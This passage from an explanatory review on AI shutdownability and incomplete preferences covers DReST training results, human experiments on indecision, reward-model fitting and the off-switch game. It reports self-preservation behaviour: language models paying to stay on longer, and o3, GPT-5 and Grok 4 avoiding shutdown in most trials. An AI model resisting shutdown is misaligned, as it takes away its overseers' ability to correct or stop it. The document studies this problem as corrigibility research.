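Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in three of its first four runs. On the fifth run, the formula multiplies the reward for another long run by 0.9 and the reward for a short run by about 1.11.

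The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward over two or more runs chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each. They call the method DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories).

The agent gets two scores, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over the lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the value of the coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected at the length it chose, averaged over its choices.

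### What trained agents did

Thornley and colleagues first used a simple learning method that keeps a separate entry for each situation. In their main grid, the agent could collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or 3 in a long run. After 131,072 runs, ten agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 on Neutrality and 0.94 on Usefulness. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.99 and 0.90, and learned to collect coins about as fast. DReST also tolerates rough estimates of m. In a grid where the researchers left out the division by m, Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

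Those agents acted only in the grid they trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. In the latest version of their results, networks with an ordinary reward scored 0 on Neutrality, while DReST networks scored 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. On Usefulness, the DReST networks scored 0.74 with both algorithms, and the ordinary networks scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from overfitting those grids.

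The results for language models have changed twice. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported a model with a Neutrality of 0.96 and perfect Usefulness. A later version of their paper added a test of whether models would give something up to influence their shutdown, and reported that DReST cut the average probability of this from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. In October 2026 the researchers announced that some of these results were partly due to the order in which the prompts listed the options. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

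The new training prompts describe a task and ask the model to choose when it will stop and how good its work will be. One prompt offers an analysis worth 5 or 3 after 50,000 steps, or worth 9 or 7 after 100,000. DReST rewards a model for varying its choice between the 5 and the 9. On unfamiliar tasks, four DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality and at least 0.99 on Usefulness. A perfectly random chooser would average about 0.90 on Neutrality, because the researchers sampled only eight answers to each prompt.

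They then gave the models choices like the one about the legal brief, where paying to stay on lowers the score at each length but raises the expected score. The models had seen no such gambles in training. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the models paid. The last two columns are for a second test in which paying raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, DReST |
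|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved all four models in the direction that Thornley's argument predicts. Added randomness can't explain the whole shift, because it would only push the figures towards 50 percent, and Qwen fell clearly below 50 on the second test. But a neutral agent would never pay, and on the main test every DReST model still paid about two thirds of the time or more. Learning to choose lengths at random in simple cases did not make these models generally unwilling to pay for more time.

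### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score leaves out a loss. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in either case he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length.

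Suppose a grid offers a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always presses the delay button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 100, the neutral agent would average 51. As Thorstad points out, its loss can grow without limit as the long run gets better. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths can lose at most half of what the ordinary agent gets, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

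Cullen and colleagues accept that their Usefulness measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because rewarding the total value of coins would teach the agent to prefer long trajectories, which they want to avoid. Thornley and colleagues also answer the grid example. They argue that an agent in the world seldom chooses between trajectories whose lengths are certain, so it would seldom choose at random. It would take the odds of shutdown as given and work as well as it could at each length, and it could still prefer to finish tasks early.

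That answer reduces what the agent gives up but doesn't eliminate it. The neutral agent with the legal brief gives up 0.4 points of expected score, and it will give up something whenever getting more time would have been worth what it took. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents do on tasks overall.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how strongly AI systems resist shutdown without special training. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading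 models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad also notes that the task involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence about what a system would do in a catastrophe. Other remedies may have smaller drawbacks, such as giving shutdown commands priority over every other goal, as Benavoli and co-authors propose.

### Agents without a memory

None of the training experiments tests trammelling. An agent gets trammelled because it remembers what it has turned down, and DReST works by keeping the agent from remembering its earlier choices of length. The grids and prompts also never offer an agent something slightly worse than an option it has just refused. The experiments show that training can produce agents that choose at random between lengths when each choice stands alone. In the terms of Wentworth's dispute with Petersen, the experiments repeat the first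 moment many times and don't test what happens afterwards.

The grid experiments give only limited evidence that these agents have gaps. In one grid, DReST agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another, they chose at random between the short run and the worse long run. Together these choices pass the sweetening test, but Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent passed it. The later networks and language models each faced many different choices, so their results are better evidence. A direct test of trammelling would give one trained model a record of its refusals, then offer it a choice between a short task and a worsened version of a long task it had turned down, and check whether its choices stopped varying.

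The experiments provide some evidence about Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that a training process might fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Fine-tuning with an ordinary reward lowered the average Neutrality score in all four language models, meaning that their choices of length became more predictable. Qwen's score fell from 0.23 to 0.03, and the others, which started at 0.12 or less, fell by smaller amounts. The models changed by learning from a reward that put every outcome on one scale, not by remembering refusals or striking bargains.

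## What experiments show about gaps in people and language models

Researchers can restart an artificial agent but not a person, and a single forced choice reveals little about what that person prefers. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a person with complete preferences could have made any choice that someone with a gap in their preferences makes.

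Experimenters let people avoid choosing. People can let a random device decide, answer "I don't know", keep something they already have, or pay to postpone the decision. Someone who is merely indifferent might also avoid choosing, so the better designs add a form of the sweetening test.

Indifference is common enough to make this precaution necessary. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 people chose one or more pairs of gift cards from each of 50 menus. The choices of 100 of them came close to maximizing a single utility function, and 83 percent of those 100 were indifferent between at least two of the pairs. The latest version, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2026), adds a treatment that doesn't force a choice, to separate indifference from indecision.

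### Paying to wait

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a choice between a sure sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. People could choose at once and get a small bonus, or wait and decide at a second session a week later. Someone who prefers one option should choose it at once, and someone who is indifferent should choose either one at once, to get the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore inferred a gap in a person's preferences when she gave up the bonus in order to wait.

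The researchers concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". *Are preferences incomplete?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that two thirds of the people whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. Their average score was about 17 percent, on a measure that would be zero for complete preferences. Riskier lotteries were no harder to compare with sure sums than safer lotteries were.

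Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that this inference assumes a link between having a gap and wanting to keep one's options open. A person with complete preferences might wait because she will know by next week whether she needs the cash. It would also be odd for a veto committee to pay to wait if its members will disagree in the same way next week, since they would gain nothing from the delay. People who pay to wait seem to expect that they will make up their minds.

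*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with real goods. People at the University of St Andrews saw every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset from each menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person, who then had to choose from it, and one person in four won the headset. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

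Of the 154 people who could defer, 35 percent did so at least once, and that group deferred at nearly half the menus. The researchers also checked whether each person's choices ever contradicted one another, and gave everyone a questionnaire about indecisiveness. The table shows the percentage of people who never contradicted themselves.

| Group | Forced to choose | Able to defer |
|---|---|---|
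| Everyone | 57 | 71 |
| Least indecisive third | 70 | 72 |
| Most indecisive third | 47 | 78 |

Forcing a choice had little effect on decisive people but a large effect on indecisive ones. This would be expected if indecisive people had gaps in their preferences and filled them haphazardly when forced to choose. Part of the improvement from letting people avoid a choice arises because those who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the rate at which random choosers would pass the same test, the overall figures were 57 and 61 percent.

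Some people may have deferred for reasons other than a gap. In the first experiment they could try the headsets before the final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more about them. The second experiment removed that opportunity, and the rate of deferral did not differ significantly. It is harder to rule out that people deferred to save effort. In the second experiment, with 26 menus and a one-in-four chance of winning, deferring at a given menu cost half a penny on average and spared people from reading the product descriptions closely. The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare. The researchers excluded 58 people for deferring at those menus and kept 86 others in the same group, though they report that their main results hold with the excluded people included.

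### Letting a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl built the sweetening into a series of 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls that were red or black. Urn A's mixture was known and went from all red to all black over the series, five balls at a time. Urn B's mixture was unknown and stayed the same. People won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour. For each choice, they could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

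Someone who thinks exactly 40 balls in urn B are winners can be indifferent only when urn A also has 40, so she should use the random device at most once. If she instead thinks urn B has between 30 and 60 winners, she has a gap whenever urn A has 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55, and she might use the device all five times. About half the participants used it more than once. When a sure payment replaced urn B, hardly anyone did, so carelessness does not explain the result.

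A liking for randomness might explain this behaviour, since some theories allow a person with complete preferences to prefer a mixture of the two urns to either urn alone. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. About half of the repeat users behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as a liking for randomness would predict, and the rest fitted both. If the two samples were alike, roughly a quarter of all participants behaved in a way that points to a gap and not to a liking for randomness.

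According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of the repeat users in the follow-up never paid a small fee to randomize, and about a third always did. Refusing to pay is good evidence that a person doesn't like randomizing. Paying is harder to interpret, because someone whose preference gap is too wide for a small fee to close might either pay or refuse.

The two explanations may sometimes be compatible. In *Difficult Decisions*, choices that violated expected utility with a single set of probabilities usually also violated far more general theories of complete preferences, and behaviour that indicated gaps tended to occur alongside deliberate randomizing. People may sometimes toss a coin when they have a gap in their preferences.

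### Saying "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had 639 main participants compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't, and another paid $11 or $9. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of these two. In each comparison, they could rank one gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know.

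To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told people that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and that they might receive the predicted gamble. The algorithm would ignore any comparison that a person said she couldn't make.

Thirty-nine percent of people said they didn't know at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. The most undecided person did so in 17 of 50. When people compared a gamble with itself, they almost always ranked the two the same, and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know, so they evidently understood the difference between ranking gambles equally and not knowing. People took 10.5 seconds on average to say "I don't know" and 8.8 to state a preference. The difference is only marginally significant, but we would expect people trying to save effort to say "I don't know" faster.

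Each person also made the same comparisons with only two answers available. In 14 percent of the cases where people had stated a preference, they now chose the other gamble. Reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people had said they couldn't make, with a correlation of about 0.8. If every reversal reveals a gap the person hadn't noticed, 98 percent of participants had at least one gap. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often interpret changing answers as evidence against stable, complete preferences. But people also make slips, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't distinguish slips from gaps.

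The participants' gaps came mostly from their tastes. About 300 new people compared the same gambles with known odds, and 37 percent of them said at least once that they didn't know, nearly the same share as before. They were unsure how much risk they wanted to take, not how likely the word was to be a verb. This result is compatible with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that people almost never randomized repeatedly between a gamble and a sure payment, because a person with gaps in 3 percent of choices would average fewer than one gap in 21 choices.

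Another 200 people made a few comparisons in which symbols stood for unknown payoffs, some of them inside long sums. Of these people, 76 percent said at least once that they didn't know. Many of them, like the insurance customer, would have ranked the options if they had known the amounts and done the arithmetic, so on Gustafsson's account they had no gap.

Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences depend heavily on how an experiment lets them express indecision. Nielsen and Rigotti review several earlier designs. When Cohen and colleagues let people say they didn't know and then made the choice for them, about 10 percent said they didn't know. When Cubitt and colleagues let people say they were unsure but still asked for a best estimate, 87 percent said they were unsure. Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomize, and between 50 and 75 percent did so in a way that suggested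 an imprecise preference. The experiments differ in other ways too, so none of these figures can be taken as the share of people with incomplete preferences.

### Keeping what one has

In all these experiments, people started without either option. The veto rule governs swaps, so it predicts very little here, just as it didn't determine which topping the pizza eater would take if she had only cheese. It makes a definite prediction only when a person already holds one of the options.

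In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) had participants choose between two simple gambles for real stakes, one of which was the status quo. Sautua varied the conditions between groups to separate two reasons for staying with the status quo. One was indecision about unknown odds, as in Bewley's theory, and the other was regret aversion, the wish to avoid having switched away from a gamble that turns out to win. Inertia played a major role in people's choices, and both reasons mattered equally. In a related experiment on spreading one's bets, Sautua (2016) found that some people stuck with a status quo gamble in a way that the major theories of choice with unknown odds don't explain.

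People therefore sometimes keep what they have because they can't rank the alternative, as the veto rule predicts. But a person with complete preferences who fears regret also refuses to swap. Sautua's result also concerns undecided beliefs, whereas the members of Wentworth's committee want different things. Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps in taste, but they didn't give people an initial option to keep, so their experiment didn't test whether such gaps make people refuse to swap.

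*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found signs of both gaps and intransitive preferences in the same data. This also counts against a strict veto committee. A committee whose members have fixed utility functions and a veto never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of utility functions can represent such a cycle. A theory could in principle allow both gaps and cycles, but economists have not yet put one into the standard form for choice under uncertainty or tested it. If the cycles are more than noise, they fit better with a committee whose membership changes from one decision to the next, or with subagents whose bids gain and lose weight.

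Nielsen and Rigotti also found that people tended to say "I don't know" when comparing gambles with very different payoffs and "exactly the same" when comparing gambles with similar ones. A committee with strict vetoes should not give the second answer, because it has a gap whenever a swap makes one member even slightly worse off and another slightly better off. The pattern would make more sense if members objected only to large losses.

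### Language models that must answer A or B

A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to measure the preferences of 23 models over 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, told it to reply with only "A" or "B", and recorded how often it chose each one. They presented each pair in both orders.

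Larger models were more decisive and gave more consistent answers when the wording or order changed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a form of emerging completeness, though they add that decisive answers might still be arranged at random. They also drew sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely a model's preferences were to form a cycle, which was below 1 percent for the largest models.

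Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, but their prompt gives a model no way to do so. A model with a preference gap between two outcomes will seem to prefer one if it always picks that one, so decisive choices are weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the human comparisons that developers use to align AI systems.

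The low rate of cycles means that the largest models either had few gaps or filled them in a consistent way. If a model has gaps in at least two of the three pairs in a set of three outcomes, and settles each gap with a fair coin, its answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. So if fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets produce a cycle, fewer than 4 percent can be of this kind.

The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and calculated the probability that the model chooses x over y as

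Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The fit improved as models grew.

This method can accommodate some gaps. Suppose a model nearly always chooses treatment A over A-, which is A with a fee, but splits evenly between B and each of them. The formula can reproduce this if B has a very large variance. Now suppose the model also nearly always chooses B over B-, which is B with a fee, and splits evenly between B- and each version of A. Because B's variance is so large, B- must have a far lower average than B, so the formula predicts that the model will nearly always choose A over B-. No averages and variances fit all six comparisons. A good fit is therefore evidence against gaps of this kind, but only if the list of outcomes includes slightly worse versions of the same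 outcome.

In the shutdown experiments of Cullen and colleagues, four language models without any special training mostly chose the same length of task each time, though they were free to vary. That makes large gaps in their preferences between lengths less likely, but a model with such a gap might also choose the same length out of habit.

A stricter test could use Nielsen and Rigotti's four answers. The researcher would need to check a model's "I don't know" against sweetened options and pairs of identical outcomes, because developers may have trained it to claim neutrality on some subjects. To test the veto rule, the researcher could tell the model that it has A and offer it B, then do the reverse in a separate conversation. A model that turns down both swaps, even when the offer is slightly improved, might have a gap or might just favor whatever it already has. Offering it a choice between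 A and B many times when it has neither would help to distinguish these explanations, since a model with a complete ranking should keep choosing the same option.

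## Learning a set of utility functions from choices

Suppose a patient must choose many times between two of three options: treatment A, treatment B and A+, which is A with a small rebate. She picks A+ over A 99 percent of the time, but splits evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. Someone with a preferential gap between A and B might well answer like this.

### Fitting one reward to a gap

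Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model first learns a reward from people's comparisons of answers, and the chatbot then learns to earn that reward. One widely used model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, gives each option X a reward r(X) and sets the probability of choosing X over Y at

1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X))).

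The developer then finds the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the patient's answers give the following result:

1. Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so let r(B) be 0. A+ and A do equally well against B, and one wins against the other as often as the other loses. The best fit therefore puts A+ at x and A at −x.
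2. At the best fit of this model, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A+ wins 99 times against A and 50 times against B, which makes 149.
3. The predicted wins are 100/(1 + e^(−2x)) against A and 100/(1 + e^(−x)) against B. They add up to 149 when x is about 0.737.

So the model predicts that she will pick A+ over A 81 percent of the time, A+ over B 68 percent and A over B 32 percent. It understates a preference she has and implies two that she lacks. More answers of the same kind would not help, because the error is in the model. If the developer collected ten times as many comparisons of A+ with A, the fitted model would predict that she picks A+ over A 96 percent of the time and A+ over B 83 percent. The strength of the false preference depends on which questions the developer asked most often.

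Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024) that when something hidden influences the answers, such as a change of criterion between questions, fitting one reward in effect ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average share of wins. By this count, the patient's A+ comes first with 149 wins out of 200, and B comes second with 100.

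Their remedy is to learn a distribution of possible scores for each option, where a wide distribution indicates conflict. When they tested it on comparisons that mixed judgments of a chatbot's helpfulness with judgments of its harmlessness, it detected the mixture. It also made the learned reward less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to trick the chatbot. But if each option has a separate distribution, the scores of A and A+ vary independently, although whatever makes the patient favour A should make her favour A+ too. Mazeika and colleagues' formula for language models has the same limitation. A set of utility functions avoids this because every function in it scores A+ above A.

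Changing the shape of the logistic curve doesn't help either. In any model that adds the same kind of independent noise to one set of scores, if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The patient picks A+ over A 99 percent of the time and A over B half the time, so under such a model she would have to pick A+ over B at least 99 percent of the time.

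Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight language models against this condition. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the answers came from a single ranking with noise, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. They then fitted a mixture of complete rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, and it often predicted new answers better than a single noisy ranking did.

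A mixture of rankings would fit the patient's choices perfectly. Half the time she would rank A+ first, A second and B last, and half the time she would rank B above both. But someone who has no preference and chooses at random could give the same answers, so forced choices can't show whether preferences are changing or missing. Extra rankings also need not reflect values. The model OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to fit its answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

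### Letting people accept more than one option

A developer could instead show the patient a menu and ask her to mark every option she would be content with. If she marks both A and B, she may be indifferent between them or have a gap. In *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006), the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how a person's answers to other menus can distinguish the two. If she is indifferent between two options, anything that rules out one also rules out the other. So if A+ is added to the menu, an indifferent patient marks only A+, while a patient with a gap marks A+ and B. This version of the sweetening test never makes her choose between options she can't rank.

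Menus of three can also reveal things that pairs can't. The holidaymaker, who can't rank quiet against company, would mark both options in any pair drawn from the cabin, the festival and the seaside town. Shown all three, she might keep the town because neither of the others beats it, or drop it because it is never her favourite, whether she leans towards quiet or company.

Either answer satisfies path independence, which requires that she accept the same options whether she considers the whole menu at once or first narrows down part of it and then chooses from what is left together with the rest. Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski proved in 1981 that, for a finite collection of options, a person's choices meet this condition exactly when some list of complete rankings explains them, meaning that she accepts an option if and only if at least one ranking ranks it first among the options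 on the menu.

If the holidaymaker drops the town, two rankings are enough, one with quiet first and one with company first. If she keeps it, the list must also include a ranking with the town first, even though no weighted average of her two utility functions puts it there. So two people with identical preferences over every pair of options can need different numbers of rankings.

These rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, and different lists can explain the same choices. The developer would have to include gambles in the menus, such as a coin flip between the cabin and the festival, to get as close to a unique set of utility functions as the uniqueness theorem allows.

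Developers could also let people decline to rank two options. Some already offer a "tie" button but often discard the ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Its main analysis leaves out ties, although the median tie rate was 21 percent among pairs of closely matched chatbots. Keeping the ties alone wouldn't be enough to identify gaps in people's preferences, because a tie can mean either a gap or indifference.

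### An algorithm that learns several utilities

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, built a method that learns several utilities from menus on which people may accept more than one option. Each option has a list of features, such as a laptop's speed and weight. The method works as follows:

1. Assume that the person has d hidden utility functions and accepts an option unless another on the menu is better on all of them.
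2. Allow for mistakes. On a menu of two options, X and Y, the probability that she accepts only X is the product, over the d functions, of Φ((u(X) − u(Y))/σ). Here Φ turns a number into a probability, as in Mazeika and colleagues' formula, and a larger σ means more mistakes. Swapping X and Y gives the probability that she accepts only Y, and the remainder is the probability that she accepts both.
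3. On larger menus, require that no accepted option beat another and that at least one accepted option beat each rejected one. She doesn't have to explain which option beat which.
4. Start from a Gaussian process for each utility, which is a probability distribution over functions that gives similar options similar values. Then update it on her answers.
5. To predict her answer to a new menu, draw many sets of functions from the updated distribution and average their predictions.
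6. Repeat with d equal to one, two, three and so on, and stop when an extra function no longer improves the prediction of answers left out of the data.

Suppose σ is 0.5. The cabin scores 1 higher than the festival on the holidaymaker's first utility function and 1 lower on her second. The formula then gives about a 96 percent chance that she will accept both and a 2 percent chance that she will accept only the cabin.

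The update in step 4 has no exact solution, so the researchers approximate it with the closest normal distribution. The common shortcut of building the approximation around the single best fit fails because swapping the labels of two utility functions gives another fit that is just as good.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices from two known utility functions. With 50 menus of three options, the score for predicting left-out choices was −882 with one function, −34 with two and −42 with three, so the method correctly chose two. Longer menus made the functions harder to learn, because a rejected option might have lost to any of several accepted ones.

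They also compared the method with a neural network that Karlson Pfannschmidt and Eyke Hüllermeier designed for the same task. On ten standard test problems, the new method predicted choices much better. The network often failed to find any functions consistent with its training data.

In a further test, they took five engineering datasets, each with three measured outputs, which they treated as three utilities. For 3D printing, the outputs were roughness, tensile strength and elongation. They compared their method with three others that need a single winner from each pair. When neither option was better on all three outputs, they picked a winner for those methods by majority of the outputs or by a coin toss. The table shows the proportion of answers that each approach predicted correctly, using the most accurate of the three single-winner methods in each case.

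| Dataset | Accepting both allowed | Winner by majority | Winner by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The method also found the correct number of utilities, three, in all five datasets. Some of the loss in the last column is unavoidable because some of the answers are random.

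These tests used only simulated choosers, built to follow the rule in step 1, so the results don't show how well the method would work for someone who drops the seaside town. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that a person is never indifferent between two different options.

### Reward models with a fourth answer

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two courses of action prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equal or call them incomparable. She might call two car journeys incomparable if one is faster and the other safer.

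The model gives each possible answer a score. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options on each of d objectives. Preferring the first option scores half the sum of δ, and preferring the second scores minus half the sum. "Equal" scores a constant α. "Incomparable" scores γ√d times the standard deviation of δ, plus a constant β. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The table shows the results for two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

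| Differences | Prefer first | Prefer second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the model harder to fit. This answer is likely if the first journey is much faster and less safe, equally likely if it is much slower and safer, but unlikely if the journeys are the same. The fitting error for such an answer therefore has a hump with a valley on either side. Training normally adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error, so it can settle in the wrong valley. Drago and colleagues prove that any model with the right behaviour for large and small differences has this problem when there are two or more objectives.

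If training settles in such a valley, the paper's bound on the resulting error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. The paper gives a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but finding it for three is an open problem. The developer must also know the number of objectives in advance. The answers determine the sum of the utilities, but recovering the separate utilities is harder.

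### When a robot defers

What a robot learns from forced answers also affects whether it will let a person overrule it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon study this with a version of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. They treat it as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts:

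1. Chance determines the person's utility function and how prone she is to mistakes.
2. She sends the robot a list of her preferences between options.
3. The robot works out how probable each utility function is, given the list, and picks an option x that might improve on the status quo, o.
4. The robot carries out x, does nothing, or defers to her. If it defers, she either lets it carry out x or switches it off, which leaves o.
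5. Both players receive whatever utility the result has for her.

Because the robot is trying to maximize her utility, she does best to send an honest list.

Suppose an online shop refunds customers immediately, and the robot proposes asking them to return the product for assessment first. The robot thinks this change is equally likely to be 10 units better or 6 units worse for the person in charge. For simplicity, assume she makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate.

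| Robot's action | She never errs | She errs 20% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Deferring is valuable because she knows something the robot doesn't. If the robot were certain that x was 2 better, it would expect a gain of 2 from carrying out x and only 1.6 from deferring to someone who errs 20 percent of the time.

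Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that this pattern is general:

- If she never errs and the robot is uncertain about her utility function, deferring is always optimal.
- If she never errs and the robot is certain, deferring is as good as its best alternative.
- If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the numbers.

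If messages carry a penalty, one robot never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. In a simulation of 1,000 people who each sent 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and three ways of approximating that uncertainty led to similar decisions.

### Why forced choices look like mistakes

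The researchers then suppose that the person makes no mistakes but has two utility functions. When she has to choose between options she can't rank, she adds the functions up with weights, and the weights vary a little each time. Let D1 and D2 be the differences between x and y on the two functions, and let t be the average weight on the first. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

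Φ((t·D1 + (1 − t)·D2) / (τ·|D1 − D2|)),

where τ is larger the more her weights vary. The approximation is good when they vary only a little.

This formula explains the patient's answers. Let A score 1 on the first function and 0 on the second, let B score the reverse, and let the rebate add 0.01 to both. With t at 0.5 and τ at 0.05, she picks A+ over A every time, splits evenly between A and B, and picks A+ over B about 54 percent of the time. She never chooses against a preference. But the formula has the same form as the standard model of someone who makes mistakes, except that the mistakes seem to get worse when the options involve a trade-off. A robot that assumes a single utility function will therefore conclude that she is error-prone, and if it is also certain of that function, it will never defer to her.

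Suppose the patient switches the robot off on a day when she leans towards the first function. The outcome is not worse than the alternative by any preference she holds. The robot calculates a loss only because it has merged her two functions at a fixed weight. But the proof depends on the robot being certain. A robot that kept track of its uncertainty might defer to her even if it wrongly assumed she had a single function. Much of the protection therefore comes from the robot's uncertainty, whether or not it allows for gaps in her preferences.

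The researchers propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn several utility functions. When the robot defers, she accepts x only if it is better than o on every function, and otherwise keeps o. If she makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, even when the robot is certain of her preferences. The robot also learns utilities for whole actions, without separating her beliefs from her tastes. This avoids the problem in the bicycle and holiday example, where averaging beliefs and tastes separately overturned a preference that both views shared.

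When x and o are incomparable, however, the robot takes no action. This is the veto rule again, and it favors the status quo in the same way.

### Putting shutdown first

The same researchers' answer to the shutdown problem doesn't use gaps:

1. Each option now has two parts, the task the robot carries out and whether it is on or off. The person commands it to stay on or to shut down.
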